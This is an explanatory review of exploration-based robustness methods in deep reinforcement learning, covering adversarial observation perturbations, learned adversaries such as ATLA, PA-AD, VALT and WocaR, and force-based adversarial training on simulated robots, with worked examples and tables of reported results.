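# Exploration-based robustness methods for deep reinforcement learning: adversarial perturbations, disturbances and high-risk exploration

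## Why an agent's training experience limits its robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward over time. Robustness is how well the learned behaviour holds up when conditions differ from those of training, for example because a sensor is noisy, the floor is slippery or somebody is interfering on purpose. The agent's training data come from its own behaviour, so it can learn nothing from situations that its behaviour never produced. Exploration-based methods therefore try to improve robustness by changing the situations the agent meets while it learns.

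### Basic concepts

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), a set of actions $A$ (the torques its motors apply), a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

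A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The rewards of an episode add up to the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A companion function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, fixes the first action as $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, has the highest value in every state at once. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states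 that can follow it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Bad outcomes enter the agent's estimates through this sum. The penalty for a fall lowers the value of the step before it, then of the step before that. An agent with no experience of falling has no penalty to propagate to earlier steps.

A table of values works for small problems, but a game screen or a robot has far too many states for one, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes value-based algorithms, which fit a network to $Q$, from policy-based algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. The classic value-based algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains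 on random samples from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is policy-based, while soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy and a Q-function together and adds a bonus for varied actions. Whatever the algorithm, the trained network returns an action for any input, including states that never came up in training, where its actions have not been checked.

### The policy determines the data

A reinforcement learning agent produces its training data by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from a data set assembled beforehand. The agent's current policy therefore determines which states it visits, and as the policy improves, the agent stops collecting data about the states where it would fail.

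Take an invented example. An agent can reach its goal along a ledge or by a detour. The ledge returns 10, or −50 if the agent falls. The detour always returns 7. If the agent falls with probability $q$, the ledge is worth on average

$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q,$$

so the detour is the better route once $q$ exceeds 0.05. Now suppose the agent trains in a simulator without wind, where $q = 0$. Every crossing of the ledge returns 10 and the agent settles on the ledge, which is the right choice in that simulator. More training does not help, since a million further crossings at $q = 0$ contain no fall. The agent never learns that wind would make the detour better. Rare failures cause a milder form of the same trouble: at $q = 0.06$ the detour is already the better route, yet an agent that tries the ledge 20 times has a 29 percent chance of never falling.

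An agent may forget the failures it has already experienced. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that DQN agents kept revisiting avoidable catastrophes as long as they kept learning, even in toy problems. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, its old failures drop out of the replay buffer or, if the buffer keeps everything, become a vanishing share of the data. Further updates then overwrite what the network learned from those failures, and the policy can drift back towards them. A large penalty does not solve this, because it works only while the failure is still in the data.

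*Trial without Error* (2017) reports a related result in the video game Pong. An agent trained under a system for blocking catastrophic actions kept attempting them about once in a hundred episodes. Setting its learning rate to zero reduced these attempts, but removing the randomness from its action choice did not. This suggests that forgetting was the cause.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how narrow a successful agent's experience is by having other agents take over partway through its runs. They trained ten agents per algorithm in each of four simulated-robot environments, kept the better half of 200 runs from each agent, sampled five states from each of those runs, and had a different agent continue from each state. The original agent had gone on to do well from these states, so some policy could clearly succeed from them.

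On Humanoid, a two-legged robot and the hardest of the four to balance, PPO agents failed in 3.9 percent of cases when they continued from their own states, and in 81.6 percent when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in the random seed. For SAC, the rates were 0.92 and 38.0 percent. Each agent had found its own fixed posture for balancing, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped. On the four-legged Ant, which is difficult to topple, failure rates stayed at 10 percent or below, so narrow experience does much less harm when the body is stable.

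In practice, a robot seldom takes over from another agent, but a shove can leave it in a posture just as unfamiliar. Lan and colleagues also tested agents trained to handle false observations. On Humanoid, these agents failed from 63 to 77 percent of the states that other agents had reached, which was somewhat better than ordinary PPO agents. On Walker2d, a simpler two-legged robot, they did slightly worse than ordinary PPO agents. Training for one kind of problem carried over poorly to another, so a method's description must state exactly which kind it trains for.

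### Where a perturbation can enter

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, illustrate the main possibilities with a self-driving car. With outside forces added as a separate case, there are five:

- Observation: a sensor reports the wrong position for the car or its neighbours, and the traffic itself stays as it was.
- Action: the policy chooses a steering angle $\alpha$ and the wheels turn by $\alpha + \epsilon$.
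- Force: a gust pushes the car sideways although the steering command goes through unchanged.
- Real state: an adversary moves a neighbouring car. If this happens after the policy has chosen its action but before the car carries it out, the action no longer fits the traffic. If it happens once the manoeuvre is over, the policy can observe the new situation and respond to it.
- Dynamics: the rules of motion change, for instance because the surrounding cars drive at other speeds than they did in training.

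Changes in dynamics also include changes to the agent's own body. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, varies a simulated robot's torso length from 0.3 to 0.5 as well as its surroundings, and separates random noise from interference that an adversary chooses. In its experiments, both standard and robust algorithms often performed poorly on difficult tasks, even with a disruption at a single point. Wu and colleagues also count rewards and the policy itself as possible targets. Corrupting rewards is a different kind of problem because it affects training, and a finished policy no longer uses rewards.

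How much a perturbation harms an agent's performance depends on whether it affects observations, actions or dynamics. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), all agents had some inherent resistance to disturbances in their actions but were more susceptible to disturbances in observations and dynamics. The methods designed for robustness did not consistently do much better than ordinary ones.

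The literature uses "state perturbation" in two senses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, use it to mean a false observation. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the state $s$ with $\nu(s)$ at the policy's input, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment still transitions from the real $s$. They give the example of a car that plans its route from faulty GPS coordinates and hits a wall. In the other sense, the state really changes, as when somebody shoves a robot. For the agent on the ledge, a false observation would misplace the edge by half a metre, while a real displacement would move the agent half a metre closer to it. "Observation perturbation" is a clearer name for the first sense, and "disturbance" covers any change to the action, the forces or the real state.

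False observations and real displacements call for different behaviour. A false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's action, as Schott and colleagues point out, whereas a displacement alters the rest of the trajectory even if the action stays the same. A policy that ignored every small change in its input would therefore be well protected against false observations but slow to react to real displacements. However, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) bounds the loss of return from altered transitions and from false observations, and the two bounds share a factor that depends on the policy and not on the adversary. Reducing that factor should help against both, though the bounds don't show whether the agent has learned to recover.

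### The robust objective and its budget

Ordinary training seeks a high nominal return, meaning the return when nothing is perturbed. Robust training puts an opponent into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \nu\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ contains every allowed adversary. A policy's robust return is the minimum over this set, meaning its expected return against the adversary that lowers it the most. Maximizing over policies then finds the one with the highest robust return. The adversary may represent a real attacker, but in robotics it is often only a device for finding bad cases.

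A threat model states the rules: what the adversary may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. The "how much" is the perturbation budget. For an observation $x$ and its altered version $x'$ it commonly takes the form

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ selects a way of measuring size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total change, so the adversary can spend all of it on a few pixels. For pushes the budget is a limit on force. Frequency matters as well: Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, combined a size limit with a fixed probability of attack on each training observation. As for knowledge, a white-box adversary has access to the policy's network and a black-box adversary does not.

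Suppose the adversary on the ledge is a wind that can raise the probability of a fall to at most $q_{\max}$, which is its budget. The robust return of the ledge is $10 - 60q_{\max}$ and that of the detour is 7. With a budget of 0.02, the ledge still has the higher robust return, at 8.8. With a budget of 0.10, its robust return drops to 4, so the robust choice is the detour, and the agent loses 3 points of nominal return on every calm day. Larger budgets generally increase this loss. Schott and colleagues warn that if the set of permitted perturbations is extremely large, the policy has to cope equally with any environment and ends up choosing every action with equal probability. The objective doesn't determine the budget, so the designer has to set it from knowledge of where the agent will work.

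Computing the minimum return over all allowed adversaries exactly is infeasible for most realistic tasks, so researchers use an adversary found by an algorithm instead. The return against that adversary is at best an upper bound on the robust return, since a stronger adversary may reduce the return further.

### Four ways of widening experience

In early attacks on trained policies, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*) changed the pixels of Atari game screens by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In many cases this cut the return by half or more. Policies from all three training algorithms they tried were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

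One response is to give the agent false observations during training, so that it practises acting on wrong readings. These can come from a fixed procedure or a second learned policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a learned policy, training agent and adversary in alternation. Another response is to apply disturbances, including pushes from an adversary that learns where they do the most harm. In the ledge example, this means turning on the wind during training, so that the data begin to include the missing falls.

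A trainer can also collect high-risk trajectories, which are episodes that end in a rare and severe failure or come close to one, and give them extra weight. One way is to optimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The extra weight only helps if the simulator can produce the failure. At $q = 0$, every crossing of the ledge returns 10, so reweighting the crossings changes nothing.

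Broad exploration exposes the agent to unfamiliar situations without an adversary, either by rewarding varied behaviour or by starting episodes from many different states. Schott and colleagues cite a proof that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, solves a certain class of robust problems. SAC, an algorithm of this type, had the lowest failure rate in nearly every comparison run by Lan and colleagues, who think the entropy bonus is probably the reason. However, the states that SAC agents visited still narrowed to a small set of successful trajectories.

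## Training on adversarially perturbed observations

The cheapest way to make false observations is to borrow a technique for fooling image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method computes how a network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, a^*)\right)$$

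Here $a^*$ is the action the network scores highest for the true observation $x$, and the loss $L$ grows as that score falls relative to the other actions' scores. The method needs only one gradient per observation, so it is practical to use throughout training.

Behzadan and Munir perturbed the observations of DQN agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.004. They started the attack when the agents were at or near their best scores, so the experiment tested whether a competent agent could adapt. When the attack hit 20 or 40 percent of observations, returns fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. At 80 and 100 percent, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir think recovery is delayed because perturbed frames have to accumulate in the replay buffer before the random training samples reflect them. This could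 explain the delay, but it doesn't explain why agents failed to recover at the higher rates, where perturbed frames accumulate faster.

Agents trained this way also coped better when an attacker later perturbed every observation, but the gain was modest. Zhang and colleagues note that on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the training raised the return under attack from −21 to −5. In their own tests, adding adversarial observations to the training data made training unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks. This is partly because a gradient attack of this kind targets only the current action. A stronger adversary could accept a harmless action now in order to lead the agent somewhere dangerous ten steps later, and an agent that has met only the weaker attack has not trained against this.

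### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process to study such adversaries. It adds to the ordinary model a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may substitute for each state $s$. With sensor noise, $B(s)$ would contain the readings within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The adversary $\nu$ picks the false observation $\nu(s)$ from this set based only on the current state.

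Suppose the agent's policy is finished and no longer changes. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. From the adversary's side, the policy and the environment merge into a single transition function:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

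An ordinary decision process has an optimal policy under mild conditions, and here that optimal policy is the strongest possible adversary. The agent's value against it satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over false observations:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the policy's exact robust return from each state, so in a small problem one can compute how badly the policy would do at worst.

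Finding the best policy is harder, because the adversary adapts to whatever policy the agent adopts. Take two positions on the ledge from the earlier example. At position $L$ the drop is on the left and the agent must step right, while at position $R$ it must step left. A correct step returns 10 and a wrong one −50. The positions are so close together that the adversary can report either as the other. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, has just two numbers to set: the probability $x$ of stepping right when the sensor reads $L$, and the probability $y$ of stepping right when it reads $R$. The adversary sends whichever reading makes the mistake more likely, so

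$$\tilde{V}(L) = 60\min(x,y) - 50, \qquad \tilde{V}(R) = 10 - 60\max(x,y).$$

The best nominal policy follows the sensor ($x=1$, $y=0$) and gets −50 in both positions. A policy that always steps right gets 10 at $L$ and −50 at $R$, and one that always steps left gets the reverse. An optimal policy must have the highest value in every state, and no policy gets 10 in both positions, so this problem has no optimal memoryless policy. A policy that tosses a coin gets −20 in each position, and no deterministic policy does at least as well in both. Zhang and colleagues prove by counterexample that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist, and that sometimes no deterministic policy does as well as a random one in every state. Neither is possible in an ordinary decision process.

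A designer who knows how often each position occurs can still choose the policy with the best average. If three crossings in four pass through $L$, always stepping right averages −5, but this policy fails at $R$. Memory is a better solution, since an agent that recalls its last few steps may know its position regardless of the sensor reading.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows that once the adversary is fixed, the agent's task is a partially observable decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions. The paper demonstrates this in a small grid with traps, where the adversary may tell the agent it is in a cell next to its true one. The optimal adversary made the agent walk into a trap endlessly. Neural network errors could not have caused this, because the agent chose its actions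 from an exact table. A policy with eight memory states earned close to the maximum reward against the same adversary, but a new adversary built against that policy might still have found a weakness.

### Smoothing the policy

Since an optimal policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues settled for limiting how much a false observation can change the agent's behaviour, an approach they justify with a bound on lost return. They add a penalty to the training loss:

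$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \kappa \sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. In this version of PPO, the policy outputs an average action and adds noise of a fixed spread, so the penalty reduces to the squared shift in the average action, scaled according to that spread.

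The trainer looks for the worst $\hat{s}$ near each state that the agent visits, but the agent never acts on it, so smoothing adds no adversarial experience. The penalty also compares only the two action distributions and doesn't measure whether the difference leads to a stumble or a fatal fall. On the ledge, it would make the agent's steps less sensitive to the sensor, but it gives the agent no reason to take the detour.

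### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) does expose the agent to the consequences of false observations. It represents both sides as neural networks and trains them in turn:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and run the agent. At each step, the adversary takes the true state $s_t$ and outputs a change $\Delta_t$. The trainer clips $s_t + \Delta_t$ so that it stays inside $B(s_t)$ and passes the result, $\hat{s}_t$, to the agent. The agent acts on $\hat{s}_t$, and the environment moves on from $s_t$.
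2. Store $(\hat{s}_t, a_t, r_t, \hat{s}_{t+1})$ and update the agent on these records with PPO.
3. Hold the new agent fixed, run it again, and store $(s_t, \Delta_t, -r_t, s_{t+1})$ for the adversary.
4. Update the adversary with PPO and return to the first step.

The agent's records contain the false observation because the agent drew its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$. PPO raises or lowers the probability of an action given the recorded input. If the record contained the true state instead, the update would change the action's probability given an input the agent never received. Storing true states gave worse results. The adversary's records contain the true state because the threat model lets the adversary see it. The adversary doesn't need access to the agent's gradients because it treats the agent as part of its environment.

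The ATLA experiments used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Some agents had an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Each agent faced six kinds of attack, ranging from random noise to 100 to 200 newly trained adversaries. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so the researchers trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness.

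The table gives the nominal return followed by the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much each component of the observation can change.

| Training method | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| PPO with gradient-based attacks | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
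| PPO with smoothing | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothing | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Training on gradient-based attacks did worse than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, which supports the complaint that these attacks are too weak to learn from. ATLA without memory improved on ordinary PPO in all four environments but had a lower worst-case return than smoothing in each of them. (According to the paper's text, it beat smoothing on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's table shows lower returns, at 976 against 1076 and 2213 against 2908.) With memory, ATLA had a higher worst-case return than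 smoothing on Hopper and Walker2d. The combination of adversary, memory and smoothing had the highest worst-case return in all four environments.

On Hopper, increasing the smoothing parameter $\kappa$ did not make up for training without an adversary. The smoothed agents still did worse under attack than the ATLA agents, and their nominal return fell to 1436 at the largest $\kappa$.

ATLA takes longer to train than ordinary PPO. The agents in the table needed 5 million steps on every robot except Ant, compared with 2 million for PPO. Progress could also be erratic. On Hopper, the combined method's return under one strong attack fell from 3181 at 80 percent of training to 2244 at the end.

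### Choosing the harmful action first

ATLA's adversary has to output a whole false observation. For Hopper this is 11 numbers, but for a video game it is an image, and learning which image does the most long-term damage is extremely slow. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, avoid this by using the fact that a false observation harms the agent only through the action it causes. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so learning which action would be harmful is much easier than learning which image would be.

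Their method, called PA-AD, splits the attack between two components. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action $\hat{a}$ the agent should be led into at each state. An "actor", which does no learning, then searches for a permitted observation that produces this action. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, the actor solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left[\pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\right],$$

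which makes the target action beat its closest rival by the widest possible margin. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so it can learn to set up a failure many steps in advance. When the agent's actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target.

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, yields the strongest adversary within the budget. In practice, the director and actor are both approximations. PA-AD also needs full access to the agent's network, so it is more plausible as a training and testing tool than as a model of an outside attacker.

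On Pong, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.0002, a standard DQN agent scored 20 against ATLA's type of adversary and −21, the lowest possible score, against PA-AD. Both adversaries were trained for the same number of steps. On RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005, the scores were 43,615 and 0. The ag ​ent therefore scored well against ATLA's type of adversary because that adversary had learned poorly.

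Sun and colleagues then put PA-AD into the alternating scheme to get PA-ATLA, and compared it with the earlier methods at the same budgets as before. Each cell below gives the nominal return, the return under ATLA's type of adversary and that under PA-AD. The ATLA agents are the strongest version, with memory and smoothing.

| Environment | PPO with smoothing | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3705 / 1076 / 856 | 3291 / 1772 / 1232 | 3449 / 1529 / 2521 |
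| Walker2d | 4487 / 2908 / 1042 | 3842 / 3663 / 1224 | 4178 / 3450 / 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3632 / 3028 / 2512 | 6157 / 5058 / 2576 | 6289 / 4872 / 3840 |
| Ant | 4292 / 2511 / −1296 | 5359 / 3765 / 220 | 5469 / 3694 / 2986 |

In the original tests, which used only the attacks available at the time, the best ATLA agent on Ant never averaged below 3765. A later attack with the same budget reduced its score to 220.

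In all four environments, ATLA agents did better than PA-ATLA agents against the type of adversary that ATLA trains on, but worse against PA-AD. The margins in ATLA's favour are small and may be noise, while PA-ATLA's range from about 1000 to nearly 2800. Still, the pattern suggests that some of what an agent learns is specific to its training opponent. PA-AD isn't always the stronger attack, since on Hopper, ATLA's type of adversary hurt the PA-ATLA agent much more than PA-AD did.

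### Reusing the agent's own value function

Both alternating methods need fresh data for the agent and for the adversary, which roughly doubles the number of environment steps. The adversary has to learn from the current agent's behaviour, which changes with each update, so old records are useless to it. This rules out the straightforward use of off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which need less data because they also learn from records of older versions of the policy.

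Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the adversary's separate learning process. For a fixed policy, what the agent loses the adversary gains, so the value to the adversary of sending $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ follows directly from the agent's own Q-function:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \hat{s}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

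This works if the agent's Q-function already accounts for the attack continuing in later steps. The trainer can then calculate the adversary's action at any stored state without running the adversary in the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues call the method virtual alternative training, or VALT.

They also replace the hard limit on the adversary with a soft one. The adversary pays a penalty for departing from a reference distribution of noise $p$, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the price. With a suitable penalty, the best adversary has an explicit form:

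$$\nu^*(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto p(\hat{s} \mid s)\exp\left(-\frac{V(s,\hat{s})}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the agent's expected value, including SAC's bonus for varied actions, when it is in $s$ and observes $\hat{s}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary concentrates on the worst observation, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches plain noise. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea to handle noise such as Gaussian noise, which has no strict maximum size and so fits poorly with a fixed $\varepsilon$. In the 2025 experiments, however, $p$ is uniform noise within the usual budget.

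VALT has two versions. VALT-SOFT trains a network to approximate the distribution above. With a set probability, VALT-EPS uses gradient search to pick the worst observation it can find, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. Both versions needed between 0.5 and 3 million environment steps on the four robots, whereas ATLA needed 10 million on three of them and 20 million on Ant.

For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues built a conventional alternating method from a SAC agent and a PPO adversary. It was less robust than VALT on nearly every robot, despite using several times as much data. They suspect that two learners adapting to each other rarely reach an equilibrium, and that a softer adversary makes training more stable.

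### Estimating the worst case without attacks

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, had earlier found another way to avoid running an adversary. Their method, WocaR, asks which actions an adversary could trick the agent into at each state:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{a : \pi(\hat{s}) = a \text{ for some } \hat{s} \in B(s)\}$$

To find this set, WocaR computes upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over the whole of $B(s)$. The limits are somewhat loose, so the set can include actions that no permitted observation would cause, which makes the estimate too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. A second Q-network, the worst-attack critic, then learns from ordinary records with the target

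$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} Q_{\text{worst}}(s_{t+1}, \hat{a}).$$

Liang and colleagues train a critic to estimate the return the agent would get if, at every future step, it took the worst action an adversary could cause. They train the policy to score well on both this estimate and the ordinary objective, with an added smoothness penalty. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they weight the penalty by how much the choice of action matters in each state, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

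WocaR replaces adversarial observations with a calculation, so in the ledge example it could lead the agent to the detour without anyone falsifying an observation. If a misread position would make the agent step off, the critic gives the whole ledge a low value. But the critic must first have learned that stepping off is bad, and its rewards come only from steps the agent has taken. If the records contain no falls, its value for a fall is a guess extrapolated from other actions, so WocaR still depends on exploration to learn how bad an action is.

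In the Atari game BankHeist, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, the WocaR agent scored 754 under the PA-AD attack, while two methods that only bound or smooth the network scored 489 and 508. Training WocaR took 18 hours, compared with 35 for Zhang and colleagues' smoothed DQN.

For Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR's worst-case return was 20 percent above PA-ATLA's with about half the training samples. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping gait may be overfitted to a particular adversary. This interpretation is reasonable and agrees with the differences between ATLA and PA-ATLA above, but a single pair of gaits is weak evidence.

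### How much the adversarial experience contributes

The clearest evidence that training with an adversary helps even without smoothing comes from the ATLA table, where two rows differ mainly in whether an adversary was present during training. Adding one to PPO with an LSTM raised the worst-case return from 784 to 1224 on Hopper, from 1259 to 3219 on Walker2d, from −886 to 2485 on HalfCheetah and from −513 to 716 on Ant. The ATLA agents also trained for longer on three of the robots, but the paper reports that extra training does not help ordinary agents under strong attacks. Adding smoothing raised the worst-case return by a further 3049 points on Ant but only 20 on Walker2d.

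The table doesn't show how much the adversary adds once an agent has both memory and smoothing, because it has no row for those two without an adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues come closer to showing this in their re-test of the main methods, which used LSTM networks wherever the published PPO code allowed it. The figures below are the lowest average returns under any of their attacks, at the same budgets as before. Most of the adversarial methods also include smoothing, but ATLA and VALT don't use it on Walker2d.

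| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 871 | 540 | −128 | −404 |
| PPO with smoothing | 1528 | 281 | 2839 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 1806 | 2359 | 3504 | 2408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1020 | 1625 | 3235 | 2700 |
| WocaR with PPO | 1575 | 3791 | 1566 | −637 |
| SAC | 2979 | 337 | −51 | −1953 |
| SAC with smoothing | 2947 | 5180 | 2026 | 68 |
| SAC with a PPO adversary | 3198 | 1343 | 1823 | −354 |
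| VALT-EPS | 3212 | 3442 | 4647 | 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2986 | 4981 | 3584 | 2757 |

Smoothing alone achieved the highest scores on Walker2d and Ant, but its results varied widely with the learning algorithm. On Walker2d it scored 5180 with SAC and 281 with PPO, while on Ant it scored 3196 with PPO and 68 with SAC. VALT-SOFT had no comparable collapse on any robot. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful for avoiding very bad results than for achieving the highest score.

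WocaR performed best among the PPO-based methods on Walker2d, as Liang and colleagues had found, but worse than undefended PPO on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues also tried to combine WocaR with SAC but could not get consistent results across the four robots.

The choice of base algorithm can matter more than the defence. On Hopper, SAC without robust training scored 2979, far above every PPO-based method and within 8 percent of the best result. A comparison between a SAC-based method and a PPO-based one is therefore weak evidence for or against training with an adversary.

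Small differences in the table mean little because scores can vary widely between episodes. Each figure comes from the median agent over twenty episodes, and VALT-EPS's 3442 on Walker2d, for example, has a standard deviation of 2428.

VALT also separates acting on false observations from learning from an estimate of the damage they could do, which ATLA combines. VALT-EPS collects its data with random noise, because searching for the worst observation at every step would take too much computation, and uses the adversary only when it updates the networks. Its result on HalfCheetah, the best in the table, shows that an agent can benefit from worst-case observations without having acted on them. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an even mix of clean and perturbed observations worked well for most robots. When they trained VALT-SOFT on Ant with only perturbed observations, the agent became so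 pessimistic that training broke down.

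## Training under adversarial forces, actions and displacements

An adversary can also learn to apply forces to the agent instead of falsifying its observations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson et al., 2017) introduced RARL, which trains a second policy to push the agent off balance.

They were more concerned with the gap between simulators and real robots than with attackers. They took from control theory the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on a robot's foot resembles a force against the direction of motion. An agent that withstands all such forces should also cope with the errors they represent, without the designer having to list those errors in advance.

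### Two policies in one simulator

RARL is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each step, both policies observe the true state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the adversary chooses a force $f_t$, and the simulator works out the next state from both:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, f_t)$$

The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. The adversary pushes the foot in Hopper, both feet in Walker2d, and the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. In a simpler task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushes the centre of the pole.

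Training holds one policy fixed while the other learns, then swaps them, a schedule that ATLA later applied to observations.

Random pushes would be simpler, but they rarely combine into the sequences that cause a fall. Suppose wind is equally likely to push the agent on the ledge towards the drop or away from it at each step, and the agent falls only after ten consecutive pushes towards the drop. Random wind has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this in any given ten steps. An adversary can learn to produce such a run gradually, because it already gains reward when a shorter run slows the agent down.

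A learned adversary can also adapt its pushes to the situation. When the cart was still and the pole tilted, Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and might run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have slowed down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air and reduced the foot's grip while it was on the ground.

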